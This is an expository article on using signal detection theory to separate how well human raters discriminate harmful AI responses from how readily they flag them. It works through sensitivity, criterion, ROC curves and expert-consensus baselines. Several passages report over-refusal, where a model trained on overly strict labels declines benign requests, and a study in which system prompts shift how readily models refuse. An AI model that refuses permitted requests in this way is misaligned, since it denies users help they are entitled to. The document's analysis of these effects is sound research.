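# Signal detection analysis of human raters' harm labels

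## What harm labels are and how a rater can differ from an expert

A harm label is a person's judgment that something an AI system wrote is harmful or benign. Chatbot developers collect many such labels, often from paid raters who are not specialists, and compare some of them with labels from experts in safety policy. A rater may disagree with an expert because the rater is poor at telling harmful responses from benign ones, or because the rater tells them apart quite well but needs more or less evidence than the expert before calling a response harmful. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology and statistics for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, gives separate measures of how well a person discriminates (sensitivity) and how much evidence the person needs before saying yes (the criterion). Few researchers have applied it directly to harm labels for AI responses, so much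 of what it can show about them rests on calculations from published tables and on constructed examples.

### The rating task

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the task in unusual detail. Raters read conversations of at most five turns, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They assessed the chatbot's last turn, which was highlighted, by answering "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions in five areas: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as endorsing a brand. In the smaller of the two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, taking a median of 120 seconds per conversation.

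If a rater answered "Yes" to any of the safety questions, their overall judgment of the conversation was "unsafe". In signal detection terms, this "unsafe" judgment is the rater's "yes", or flag. The rule sets a low threshold for flagging, and a stricter rule for combining the answers would have produced fewer flags from the same people.

Other projects collect one verdict against a written definition. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts saw the prompt, the full dialogue, the model's response and the definition of one narrow category of harm. They marked a response safe if it refused the harmful request, steered the user towards a safe alternative, explained how to prevent the risk, or contained only general information that the definition allowed. Under the guidelines of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for South-East Asian languages and cultures, a response that refuses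 to answer is also safe.

Some raters judge the whole exchange, although the task is to judge the chatbot's response. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels in the DICES data and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found that some raters flagged conversations in which the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely.

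Long definitions bring problems too. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave four annotators a document defining each category of harm; the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. They examined 91 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with most of the language models given the same document. Annotators had flagged content that looked harmful on the surface, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the tests in the definition. They had also assigned conversations to a neighbouring category and so failed to flag them under the category they were labelling. The first habit adds flags and the second removes them, so a count of disagreements alone would not distinguish them.

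### What the labels are for

Berlin and Swanda list the main users of harm labels: guardrails that block harmful content as it appears, teams that produce training data, and evaluators who measure how safe a model is. A guardrail is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Its developers adjust it during training until its outputs match the labels that people gave, then test it by comparing its outputs with labels held out from training. *GLiGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a classifier whose training data include people's judgments of whether each prompt and each response was safe. Its developers used those judgments unchanged, so any bias the raters had was passed on to the classifier.

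Labels also enter chatbot training through reward models, which score responses so that training can favour the better ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its reward model on pairs of responses. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. For a safe prompt, the rejected response was a needless refusal. It used a content safety classifier to find some of the unsafe responses. If such a classifier was trained on human labels, the raters' habits can pass through it to the reward model.

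If raters flag many harmless responses, a model that learns from their labels may come to refuse harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines this fault, over-refusal, as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the balance between safety and other abilities to both training methods and the guidelines developers use to select their data.

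### Four outcomes and two raters

Disagreement over labels is common. When annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, they changed the safe or harmful label on 27.5% of them. This percentage measures the amount of disagreement but not its direction. Measuring direction requires treating one side's labels as the standard. The label a rater is scored against is called the reference label, and it usually comes from an expert or a panel of experts.

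A rater's yes-or-no judgment can have four outcomes when compared with the experts' reference label. If the experts labelled a response harmful, flagging it is a hit and not flagging it is a miss. If they labelled it benign, flagging it is a false alarm and not flagging it is a correct rejection.

Two hypothetical raters judge the same 200 responses, which experts have labelled as 100 harmful and 100 benign. Rater A flags 90 of the harmful responses and 30 of the benign ones. Rater B flags 70 of the harmful responses and 10 of the benign ones.

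| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 30 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | 70 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all responses flagged | 60% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa with the experts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Raters A and B are each right about 160 of 200 responses. But three quarters of A's errors are flags on benign responses, while three quarters of B's are failures to flag harmful ones. To get both to match the experts, a supervisor would have to tell A to flag less readily and B to flag more readily, which can't be learned from their shared accuracy of 80%. Signal detection measures, which require only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, show that A and B distinguish harmful from benign responses equally well and differ only in how readily they flag.

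Automatic moderators also err in opposite directions, and to a greater degree. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that Llama-3.1-8B raised a false alarm on 85% of benign content, averaged over several benchmarks, and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 10% and missed 54%. The Llama model flagged readily, but it was also poor at telling harmful content from benign. It flagged 92% of the harmful content and 85% of the benign, so a flag from it was weak evidence of harm. A rater can have both faults, and the direction of the errors does not show how large each fault is.

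### Why the usual statistics do not separate the two faults

Accuracy combines a rater's ability to tell harmful responses from benign ones with their readiness to flag. Suppose that Rater C flags 98 of 100 harmful responses and 50 of 100 benign ones, while Rater D flags 74 and 26. Both are 74% accurate. C's figures come from an example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), in which a participant recognises 98% of the faces shown earlier but also mistakes half of the new faces for old ones. On the theory's assumptions, this participant separates old faces from new as well as someone who gets 84% of each right. Rater C could therefore reach 84% accuracy just by flagging less readily. Rater D already misses as many harmful responses as they wrongly flag benign ones, so they could reach 84% only by getting better at telling the two apart.

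Accuracy also depends on how many harmful responses the set contains. If A and B rate a new set of 200 responses, of which only 20 are harmful, and each flags the same shares of harmful and benign responses as before, A's accuracy falls to 72% and B's rises to 88%. If 180 of the 200 are harmful, A's accuracy is 88% and B's is 72%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings, similarly notes that on benchmarks where many cases belong to the class to be detected, answering "yes" more readily can raise accuracy while discrimination stays constant or gets worse.

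The flag rate, the share of all responses that a rater flags, is not a reliable measure of strictness on its own. Rater A flags 60%, but so would someone who flagged six responses in ten without reading them, and that person would be right only half the time on the balanced set. A high flag rate may even be correct if most of the set is harmful. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the share of randomly chosen posts that one model flagged rose from 28.1% to 55.1% when its instructions contained a different kind of example. This rise might have been mistaken for better detection if human annotators had not judged the same posts. They flagged only 2.4% of them, which means that nearly all the model's extra flags were false alarms.

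Researchers who report on the quality of safety labels often turn to agreement statistics, of which Cohen's kappa is a standard one. *Code Red!* (2025), for which three of the authors labelled responses to programming requests for harmfulness, describes such measures as agreement "while normalising for chance". The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

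where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept to their own flag rate but placed the flags at random. The correction sounds as if it ought to deal with a rater who flags too readily. It does not. When half the responses are harmful by the reference, chance agreement is 50% whatever the rater's flag rate, and kappa reduces to twice the accuracy minus one. It is therefore 0.60 for both A and B, and 0.48 for both C and D, although C and D have quite different faults. On a set with 10% harmful responses kappa does separate A (0.28) from B (0.47), but with 90% harmful responses the two values change places, so the gap reflects the make-up of the set as much as anything about the raters.

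Kappa also does not show the direction of disagreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety judgments with those of human annotators and found an average kappa of 0.64, or 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The paper takes this as a sign that many of the differences come from borderline cases and not from systematic unreliability in the automatic judge. That may be right, but borderline cases are also where a difference in criterion would appear. A judge that required slightly less evidence to label a response unsafe would agree with the annotators on clear cases and differ from them on doubtful ones, always in the same direction, and kappa would still look respectable.

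A high kappa among the raters is weaker evidence still, because it involves no outside standard. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts discussed 50 sample cases until they agreed on how to read them. They later reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.74 on a set of items that had at first split them three ways, which the paper treats as confirming that the annotation is reliable. The figure is decent evidence that they applied the same standard, but it could have been just as high if all three had been too quick to flag items.

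The familiar statistics are still useful. Someone who knows a rater's accuracy and flag rate, and the share of harmful responses in the set, can calculate the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. But if a paper reports only one of the familiar statistics, readers can't distinguish the two faults.

### Origins of the theory, and the word "conservative"

Signal detection theory developed in the 1940s and 1950s, partly from research on military radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint trace on a noisy screen was an aircraft. It also grew out of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Wixted traces the central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies from one lift to the next because of noise in the nervous system. In 1954, Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied similar reasoning to yes-or-no tasks. The theory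 has since spread to medical diagnosis and policing, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label posts for bullying and harassment.

In signal detection, a conservative observer is reluctant to say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), on when language models decide to act, uses the word this way, as does *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), where a conservative bias is a tendency to call hazardous images safe. In writing on AI safety and content moderation, the word can mean nearly the reverse, so a rater who flags almost everything, whom a psychologist would call liberal, is conservative to a safety team. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), for example, warns that "overly conservative" moderation could shut out benign content that advertisers might have wanted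 to appear beside.

"Strict" and "lenient" avoid the clash. A strict rater flags more readily than the standard of comparison, and a lenient rater flags less readily. People who work on safety already use the words in much the same way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses two policies for AI judges that cover the same six categories of harm. Under the strict policy, a judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it should lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. Both words are relative, so Rater A is strict compared with Rater B, but one expert from the panel, judging the same 200 responses alone, might be stricter than either.

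## How hit and false-alarm rates give sensitivity and criterion

Rater A flagged 90 of 100 harmful responses and 30 of 100 benign ones. Rater B flagged 70 of the harmful responses and 10 of the benign ones. Using signal detection theory to estimate from these counts how well each rater distinguishes harmful from benign responses, and how readily each one flags, requires a model of what happens between reading a response and judging it.

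### Evidence, two distributions and a threshold

A rater who reads a response forms an impression of how harmful it looks. The theory represents the strength of that impression as a single number, called the evidence. Instructions for making a weapon might produce a high number, a cake recipe a low one, and advice about drug doses something in between. If the number is above the rater's threshold, the rater flags the response. *Fairness On The Ground* cautions that this is a model of behaviour, so raters need not be able to state their threshold as a number.

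In some tasks, a researcher can observe the evidence behind each decision. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the threshold. A harm rater's evidence is private, so a researcher has to infer both the evidence and the threshold from the pattern of flags.

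Some harmful responses look more harmful than others, and the same response may look different to the same rater on another day. The harmful responses in a set therefore produce a spread of evidence values, and the benign ones produce another spread that is lower on average. The theory models each spread as a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, in its simplest version, gives both the same standard deviation. Evidence has no natural unit, so the benign mean can be set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The harmful mean is then d', the rater's sensitivity. At d' = 0, the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell harmful responses from benign ones. At d' = 3, the curves barely overlap, and a rater with a threshold halfway between the means would mislabel only about 7% of each kind.

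Let t be the threshold, measured from the benign mean. The false-alarm rate is the share of the benign curve that lies above t, and the hit rate is the share of the harmful curve that lies above it:

F = 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(−t)

H = Φ(d' − t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with d' = 2 and t = 0.5, where 30.85% of the lower curve and 93.32% of the upper one lie above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would increase both percentages and raising it would reduce them, so the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves move farther apart.

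### Inverting the rates

A researcher starts from the other end, with H and F in hand. The function z undoes Φ. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.90) is 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. Applied to the two equations above, it gives

z(F) = −t

z(H) = d' − t

and subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F).

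The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means, which is at d'/2:

c = t − d'/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

When c is 0, the share of harmful responses the rater misses equals the share of benign responses they wrongly flag. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the false-alarm rate exceeds the miss rate. A positive c means the reverse.

For Rater A, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d' = 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81 and c = −½ (1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. For Rater B, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d' is again 1.81, but c is +0.38. The two d' values are exactly equal because each rater's miss rate equals the other's false-alarm rate. A's criterion shift relative to B is −0.38 − 0.38 = −0.76.

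With two equations and two unknowns, every pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1 yields exactly one d' and one c. Wixted makes the same point graphically, noting that there is only one way to draw two normal curves of equal width and a threshold so that they fit the data. The model therefore fits any single pair of rates perfectly, so one pair can never show that the model is wrong.

Sign conventions for these formulas differ between sources, so anyone combining them should check the signs. WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection* uses A's two rates in an exercise and also gets 1.806, but it measures z from the upper end of the distribution and so subtracts the hit term from the false-alarm term. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from c, which makes c positive when a rater is inclined to say yes.

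### Midpoint or benign mean

The threshold can be measured from either of two zero points, and the choice can change how the same rater is judged. Suppose Rater E has d' = 1 and c = 0. E's hit rate is 0.69 and false-alarm rate is 0.31, almost the same as A's false-alarm rate of 0.30. The table compares E with the four raters from the earlier examples. All the figures are calculated from constructed rates, using the equal-width model.

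| Rater | H | F | d' | c (from midpoint) | t (from benign mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 1.28 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

E is slightly stricter than A by the raw threshold t, but A is clearly stricter by c. The two measures disagree because t equals −z(F), so it depends only on the false-alarm rate and not on hits. E raises about as many false alarms as A because E discriminates poorly, and telling E to flag less would be a poor trade-off. If E moved the threshold far enough to reduce false alarms to B's 10%, E's hit rate would fall to 39%, compared with 70% for B.

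*Sensitivity or Criterion?* measures the criterion, c, from the midpoint, as here, while *Fairness On The Ground* uses the raw threshold, t, to infer how the labeller weighs the two kinds of error. Both are legitimate, but comparing a t from one paper with a c from another introduces an error of d'/2.

Measuring from the midpoint also has a drawback, because c can change when the rater's threshold does not. If the threshold stays at t = 0.5 while the harmful responses in the set become more blatant, so that d' rises from 1 to 2, c falls from 0 to −0.5 even though the rater treats benign content the same way. It is therefore safest to compare criteria between raters who judged the same responses, because differences in material then can't explain differences in c.

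### The likelihood ratio

Older work often describes bias with β, a ratio of heights. At any value of the evidence, one can divide the height of the harmful curve by the height of the benign curve, which gives the relative likelihood of seeing that much evidence from a harmful response and from a benign one. β is this ratio at the threshold. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example the heights are 0.1295 and 0.3521, so β is 0.37. On the equal-width model it follows directly from the two measures already defined:

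ln β = c × d' = ½ [z(F)² − z(H)²].

Rater A's β is 0.50, so A flags a response if the evidence is at least half as likely to come from a harmful response as from a benign one. B's β is 1.98, so B requires evidence that is about twice as likely to come from a harmful response as from a benign one. D and E, with c = 0, both have a β of 1.

β is an imperfect measure of strictness because it also depends on sensitivity. A rater with c = −0.38 has a β of 0.68 if d' is 1 and of 0.32 if d' is 3. A rater who cannot discriminate at all and flags 95% of everything has a β of exactly 1, which is supposed to indicate no bias, although their c is −1.64. Stanislaw and Todorov report that β has historically been the most popular measure but that many authors now recommend c, partly because c does not change with d'. Another reason they give is that some researchers find it more plausible that people compare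 the evidence with a cut-off than that they compute a ratio of likelihoods. β is still important for finding a rater's best threshold, because the seriousness of errors and the prevalence of harm affect that threshold through the likelihood ratio.

### The path traced by a moving criterion

If a rater kept the same d' and moved only the threshold, the pair (F, H) would travel along a curve. Plotted with the false-alarm rate across and the hit rate upwards, this is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Solving the two earlier equations for H gives its formula, H = Φ(z(F) + d'). A and B lie on one and the same curve:

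| Criterion c, with d' = 1.81 | F | H | Accuracy when half the set is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 72% |
| −0.38 (Rater A) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 82% |
| +0.38 (Rater B) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 80% |
| +1.00 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 72% |

Moving either A's or B's criterion to the midpoint would raise accuracy on a balanced set by less than two percentage points. Accuracy changes little as the criterion moves near the peak, so raters with quite different criteria can have similar percentages correct.

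A curve of this kind also shows why accuracy and kappa are poor measures of discrimination. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, Swets (1986) drew the lines along which each of ten indices stays constant and compared them with ROCs from real observers. The lines for accuracy and kappa are straight, which would be correct if the evidence had only two or three levels and people guessed at random whenever it was inconclusive. Swets found that the real ROCs bend, as expected if evidence varies continuously. This is why C and D have the same accuracy (74%) and kappa (0.48) but different d' values (2.05 for C and 1.29 for D). They lie on the same straight line but on different ROCs.

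The area under the curve summarises discrimination across all criteria at once. It is 0.5 for a rater at chance and 1 for a perfect one. It has a concrete meaning as well: if the rater saw one harmful and one benign response side by side and had to pick the harmful one, the area is the share of pairs they would get right. Choosing the stronger of two impressions needs no threshold, so strictness has no bearing on the result. With curves of equal width, the area and d' convert into each other:

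area = Φ(d'/√2), or d' = √2 × z(area).

A and B both have an area of 0.90, C has 0.93, D has 0.82 and E has 0.76. The conversion is useful when a system gives graded scores. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how well language models distinguish AI-written texts from human-written ones, and computes d' from the area under the curve of the models' scores. It computes the criterion separately, from the yes-or-no answers obtained at each model's own cut-off.

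### Whether the criterion moves on its own

The independence of d' and c is a mathematical property. It matters in practice because, in several human tasks, people's readiness to say yes can change without changing how well they discriminate. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on mock juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. Factory inspectors tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion drifts, which remedies for failing sensitivity would not fix. Radiologists provide the closest parallel to harm raters. In 1949 the president of their North American society called attention to how often colleagues read the same X-ray differently. Different criteria turned out to explain part of the disagreement. Radiologists then received instructions to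 go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

The best evidence for language models comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Mean c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. Prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in c left unexplained by the other factors, but only 8% for d'. The individual values are rough because the three most advanced models were given no more than 30 requests each and a small language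 model classified which responses were refusals. The contrast between c and d' is large enough that it probably holds despite both problems.

A change expected to move only the criterion may also move sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) expected temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to affect only the criterion. The models answered factual questions, and their confidence in each answer served as the evidence. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature shifted c from roughly −2.9 to −1.4 in the reported range, but it also increased the area under the curve by between 0.07 and 0.15. Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answer itself, and therefore what the model is judging. Something similar could happen with people. An instruction to "be careful" might lower a rater's threshold, or it might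 make them read more slowly and discriminate better, and it takes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to tell which.

### When the harmful distribution is wider

These calculations all assume that the two curves are equally wide, which may not be true for harm labels. Harmful responses can range from detailed instructions for violence to a faintly demeaning joke, so the evidence of harm might vary more across them than across ordinary benign answers.

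Researchers can test the assumption of equal widths if raters give graded answers, such as a confidence from 1 to 6, because each step on the scale acts as a threshold and gives its own point on the ROC. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the benign curve divided by that of the harmful curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Swets reviewed data from perception, memory, aptitude testing, lie detection, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis, and found slopes mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, though a few were as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5. Cacioli gives about 0.80 as typical of human recognition memory and found slopes below 1 for language models in all 42 conditions tested. None of these figures comes from people judging the harmfulness of AI responses, but they make equal widths a poor default for fine distinctions.

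What goes wrong can be worked out. If the harmful curve has mean μ, the usual formula returns

z(H) − z(F) = sμ + (1 − s)t,

so the calculated d' now depends on the threshold. Take μ = 2 and s = 0.8, and let two raters share these curves, one with A's false-alarm rate of 0.30 and the other with B's 0.10. Their hit rates are 0.88 and 0.72, and their calculated d' values are 1.70 and 1.86. They discriminate equally well, yet the stricter one looks worse. Swets shows how far this can go: along one curve with a strongly unequal spread, d' runs from about 2.7 at the lenient end to about 1.3 at the strict end. With a wider benign curve the bias tends the other way. Stanislaw and Todorov's invented data, in which the benign-type trials vary more, give d' values between 0.84 and 1.86 for one observer, depending on which step of the rating scale serves as the threshold.

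Unequal curve widths distort the criterion less than they distort sensitivity. For raters who share the same pair of curves, c still rises whenever the threshold rises, so their order from strict to lenient is correct. Only the size of the gap between their values of c changes. In the example, the gap is 0.68, but it would be 0.76 for the same two thresholds if the widths were equal.

If s is known, a researcher can replace d' with a measure that allows for it:

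d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

In Cacioli's version of this formula, s multiplies z(H) instead of z(F), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio. With s = 0.8, Rater A's d_a would be 1.88 and Rater B's 1.71. The claim that A and B discriminate equally well therefore depends on assuming equal widths, but A is stricter either way. Swets recommends reporting the area under a curve fitted without fixing its slope, which avoids this problem when the data allow it. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the equal-width formulas and found that the prompt family with the highest criterion also had a higher d' than two other families. A wider spread of evidence from unsafe requests could produce that pattern with no change in discrimination, but their reported results don't show whether it did.

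With equal widths, more evidence always means a higher probability that the response is harmful, as *Fairness On The Ground* notes in defence of the equal-width assumption. If the harmful curve is wider, it rises above the benign one again at the far low end, so the probability of harm would rise again for the most innocent-looking responses. In the example, this happens only about 8 standard deviations below the benign mean, where there are practically no responses.

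The shape of the curves may matter more than their width. *Fairness On The Ground* points out that posts could fall into three groups, the obviously violating, the obviously benign and the truly ambiguous, and that two normal curves cannot represent three clusters. Adding obviously benign responses to a test can also make raters look more skilled and less strict. If Rater A's set gained 100 such responses and A flagged none of them, A's false-alarm rate would halve to 0.15. Calculated d' would rise from 1.81 to 2.32 and c would move from −0.38 to −0.12, without any change in how A judges a doubtful response.

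## Expert consensus as the standard of comparison

Whether a flag counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on the reference label, and experts often disagree about that label. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reports disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing, where experts interpret satellite images. Dataset developers need a rule for combining the experts' judgments into one label per response, and their choice of rule affects how strict a rater looks.

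### How several judgments become one label

The cheapest method is to have one expert label everything. The labels then reflect that person's criterion, and nobody can tell which of them a colleague would have disputed. For the DICES conversations, Aroyo and colleagues had one in-house expert label each conversation and a pool of five others verify the label. Verification should catch slips, but someone who sees a label before judging may be inclined to accept it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes evidence that people who check a machine's plausible suggestions tend to confirm them. Experts may not defer to a colleague in the same way. If they do, the verified labels for doubtful responses will still mostly reflect the first expert's criterion.

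Majority voting avoids this if the experts vote separately. Medical researchers have long used it. For *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* (2022), paediatricians classified each child's infection without seeing one another's answers. Each case received the majority's label, or "indeterminate" if there was no majority. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) required three of five emergency physicians to agree on a heart trace, and a cardiologist settled the cases where no three did. When an odd number of experts choose between "harmful" and "benign", there is always a majority, so a 3–2 vote gives the same label as a 5–0 vote, and the difference is lost unless the developers keep the votes.

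A majority rule also sets its own criterion. Suppose that each of five experts independently has a 30% chance of flagging a doubtful response. A majority will flag it only 16% of the time. If one flag were enough to label the response harmful, the figure would be 83%, and if all five had to agree, it would be 0.2%. The experts are equally strict in all three cases. In US medical device regulation, the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) counts the rule for combining several results as part of the reference standard.

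Experts can also resolve disagreements through discussion. In the pilot project of *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (2014), three experts separately diagnosed eleven written cases of suspected neurodegenerative disease, then met to resolve their differences. Average consensus rose from 52% to 94%, but the experts' average confidence did not rise from its initial 85%. Some may have learned of a detail they had overlooked, while others may simply have deferred to their colleagues. Munir and colleagues are more hopeful about discussion, citing research on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71% and local experts resolved it by explaining the context to one another. Discussion probably helps most when one expert knows something the others don't, but it is less clear whether it can settle how much evidence of harm is enough.

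A unanimous panel might still disagree with another panel. For *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018), the researchers split six specialists into two panels and had both diagnose the same 20 patients to see how closely the panels agreed. Few readers of a dataset could check this agreement themselves, so Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, recommend details about the panel that every study should report. For an analysis of strictness, the most useful detail is each expert's own vote, recorded before any discussion.

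### The zero point for a criterion shift

A c of 0 means that a rater's two error rates are equal. A rater with a c of 0 may still be more or less strict than the experts, because the experts may not have a c of 0.

In a hypothetical panel, six experts judge 200 responses and all agree on 160 of them. On each of the other 40, every expert has a 30% chance of flagging the response as harmful, independently of the rest. If the majority of five experts serves as the reference for the sixth, it will label only about 6.5 of the 40 doubtful responses harmful on average, because five experts who each lean towards "benign" seldom produce three flags. If this reference divides the whole set into 100 harmful and 100 benign responses, the sixth expert will miss about 4.6 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10 of the benign ones. That gives the sixth expert a c of −0.20, even though all six are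 equally strict. The majority vote labels most of the doubtful responses benign, so most of the sixth expert's flags on them count as false alarms.

A criterion shift is a rater's c minus the c of a stated comparison. If the typical expert has a c of −0.20 and Rater A has a c of −0.38, A's shift is −0.38 − (−0.20) = −0.18. A is stricter than the typical expert, but the shift is only about half the size of A's c. Rater B, with a c of +0.38, has a shift of +0.58. A rater with balanced errors has a c of 0 and would be more lenient than the typical expert by 0.20.

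To find this baseline, an analyst can leave out one expert at a time, form a consensus from the others, and calculate c for both the omitted expert and the rater against that consensus. Subtracting the expert's c from the rater's and averaging the differences over all the experts gives the rater's shift. Leaving out the expert's own vote follows the FDA's advice not to compare a test with a procedure that uses the test's own result, because the two will tend to agree. If all three votes in a panel of three counted, for example, each expert would have the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed, and could never be wrong on those responses. This procedure is a suggested extension of the FDA's advice to panels of experts, not an established method for harm labels.

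An expert baseline, which scores each expert against the majority vote of the others, requires the rater and the experts to judge the same responses, since the criterion c changes with the material. Omitting one expert should leave an odd number, or the analyst will need a rule for ties. The experts must also have voted independently, because an expert who has seen the others' verdicts is no longer a fair comparison. DICES provides only one expert label for each conversation, so analysts cannot calculate an expert baseline from those labels.

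The spread of the experts' criteria matters as well as their average. If six experts had criteria of −0.55, −0.35, −0.25, −0.15, 0 and +0.10, their mean would be −0.20 and Rater A would be stricter than five of them. But A would still be within the panel's range, and a developer who found A's strictness unacceptable would also have to find the strictest expert's unacceptable.

A difference in skill complicates the comparison. The typical expert in the constructed panel has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, while A's rates are 0.90 and 0.30. A flags three times as many benign responses as the expert, but the shift in c is small because A also misses more harmful ones. With the raw threshold t, which depends only on false alarms, the shift would be −0.76. Reporting both rates beside the shift shows readers that A's extra false alarms come mostly from poorer discrimination.

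### Mistakes in the reference labels

The experts' consensus may also be wrong. Suppose there is a fact about which responses are harmful, and that the consensus mislabels 10% of the truly harmful responses and 10% of the truly benign ones, independently of the rater's mistakes. The table shows how Raters A and B would then appear.

| Truly harmful share of the set | A's H | A's F | A's d' | A's c | B's c | A's c minus B's |
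|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a perfect reference | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −0.76 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.76 | +0.13 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.35 | −0.32 | +0.32 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.62 |

On a balanced set, A looks less skilled than before but about as strict. When only 10% of the responses are harmful, A appears slightly lenient. Of 1,000 responses, 100 are then truly harmful and 900 truly benign. The reference correctly labels 90 of the harmful ones, but it also labels 90 benign ones harmful, so half of the 180 responses in its "harmful" group are benign. A flags 90% of the truly harmful half and 30% of the benign half, so A's measured hit rate is 60%. The "benign" group has 820 responses, only 10 of them truly harmful, so A's false-alarm rate barely changes. When A correctly passes a benign response that the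 reference labels harmful, it counts as a miss, and this happens often enough to hide A's strictness.

When most responses are harmful, the same error rate mostly contaminates the benign group, and A looks stricter than they are. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) describes the same pattern in medicine, where an imperfect reference distorts the hit rate less and the false-alarm rate more as a disease becomes more common. Foody simulated a classifier that was right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones. When 10% of cases were positive and 10% of the reference labels had independent errors, the classifier still appeared to be right on 79% of negatives, but his method gives it a hit rate of only 50%. These rates would move its c from 0 to about +0.41.

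The gap between A's and B's c is much more robust than either value alone. It is between −0.62 and −0.64 at all three shares in the table and has the correct sign each time. This is another reason to measure strictness against a comparison group that judged the same responses, because the same faulty labels affect both values in the subtraction.

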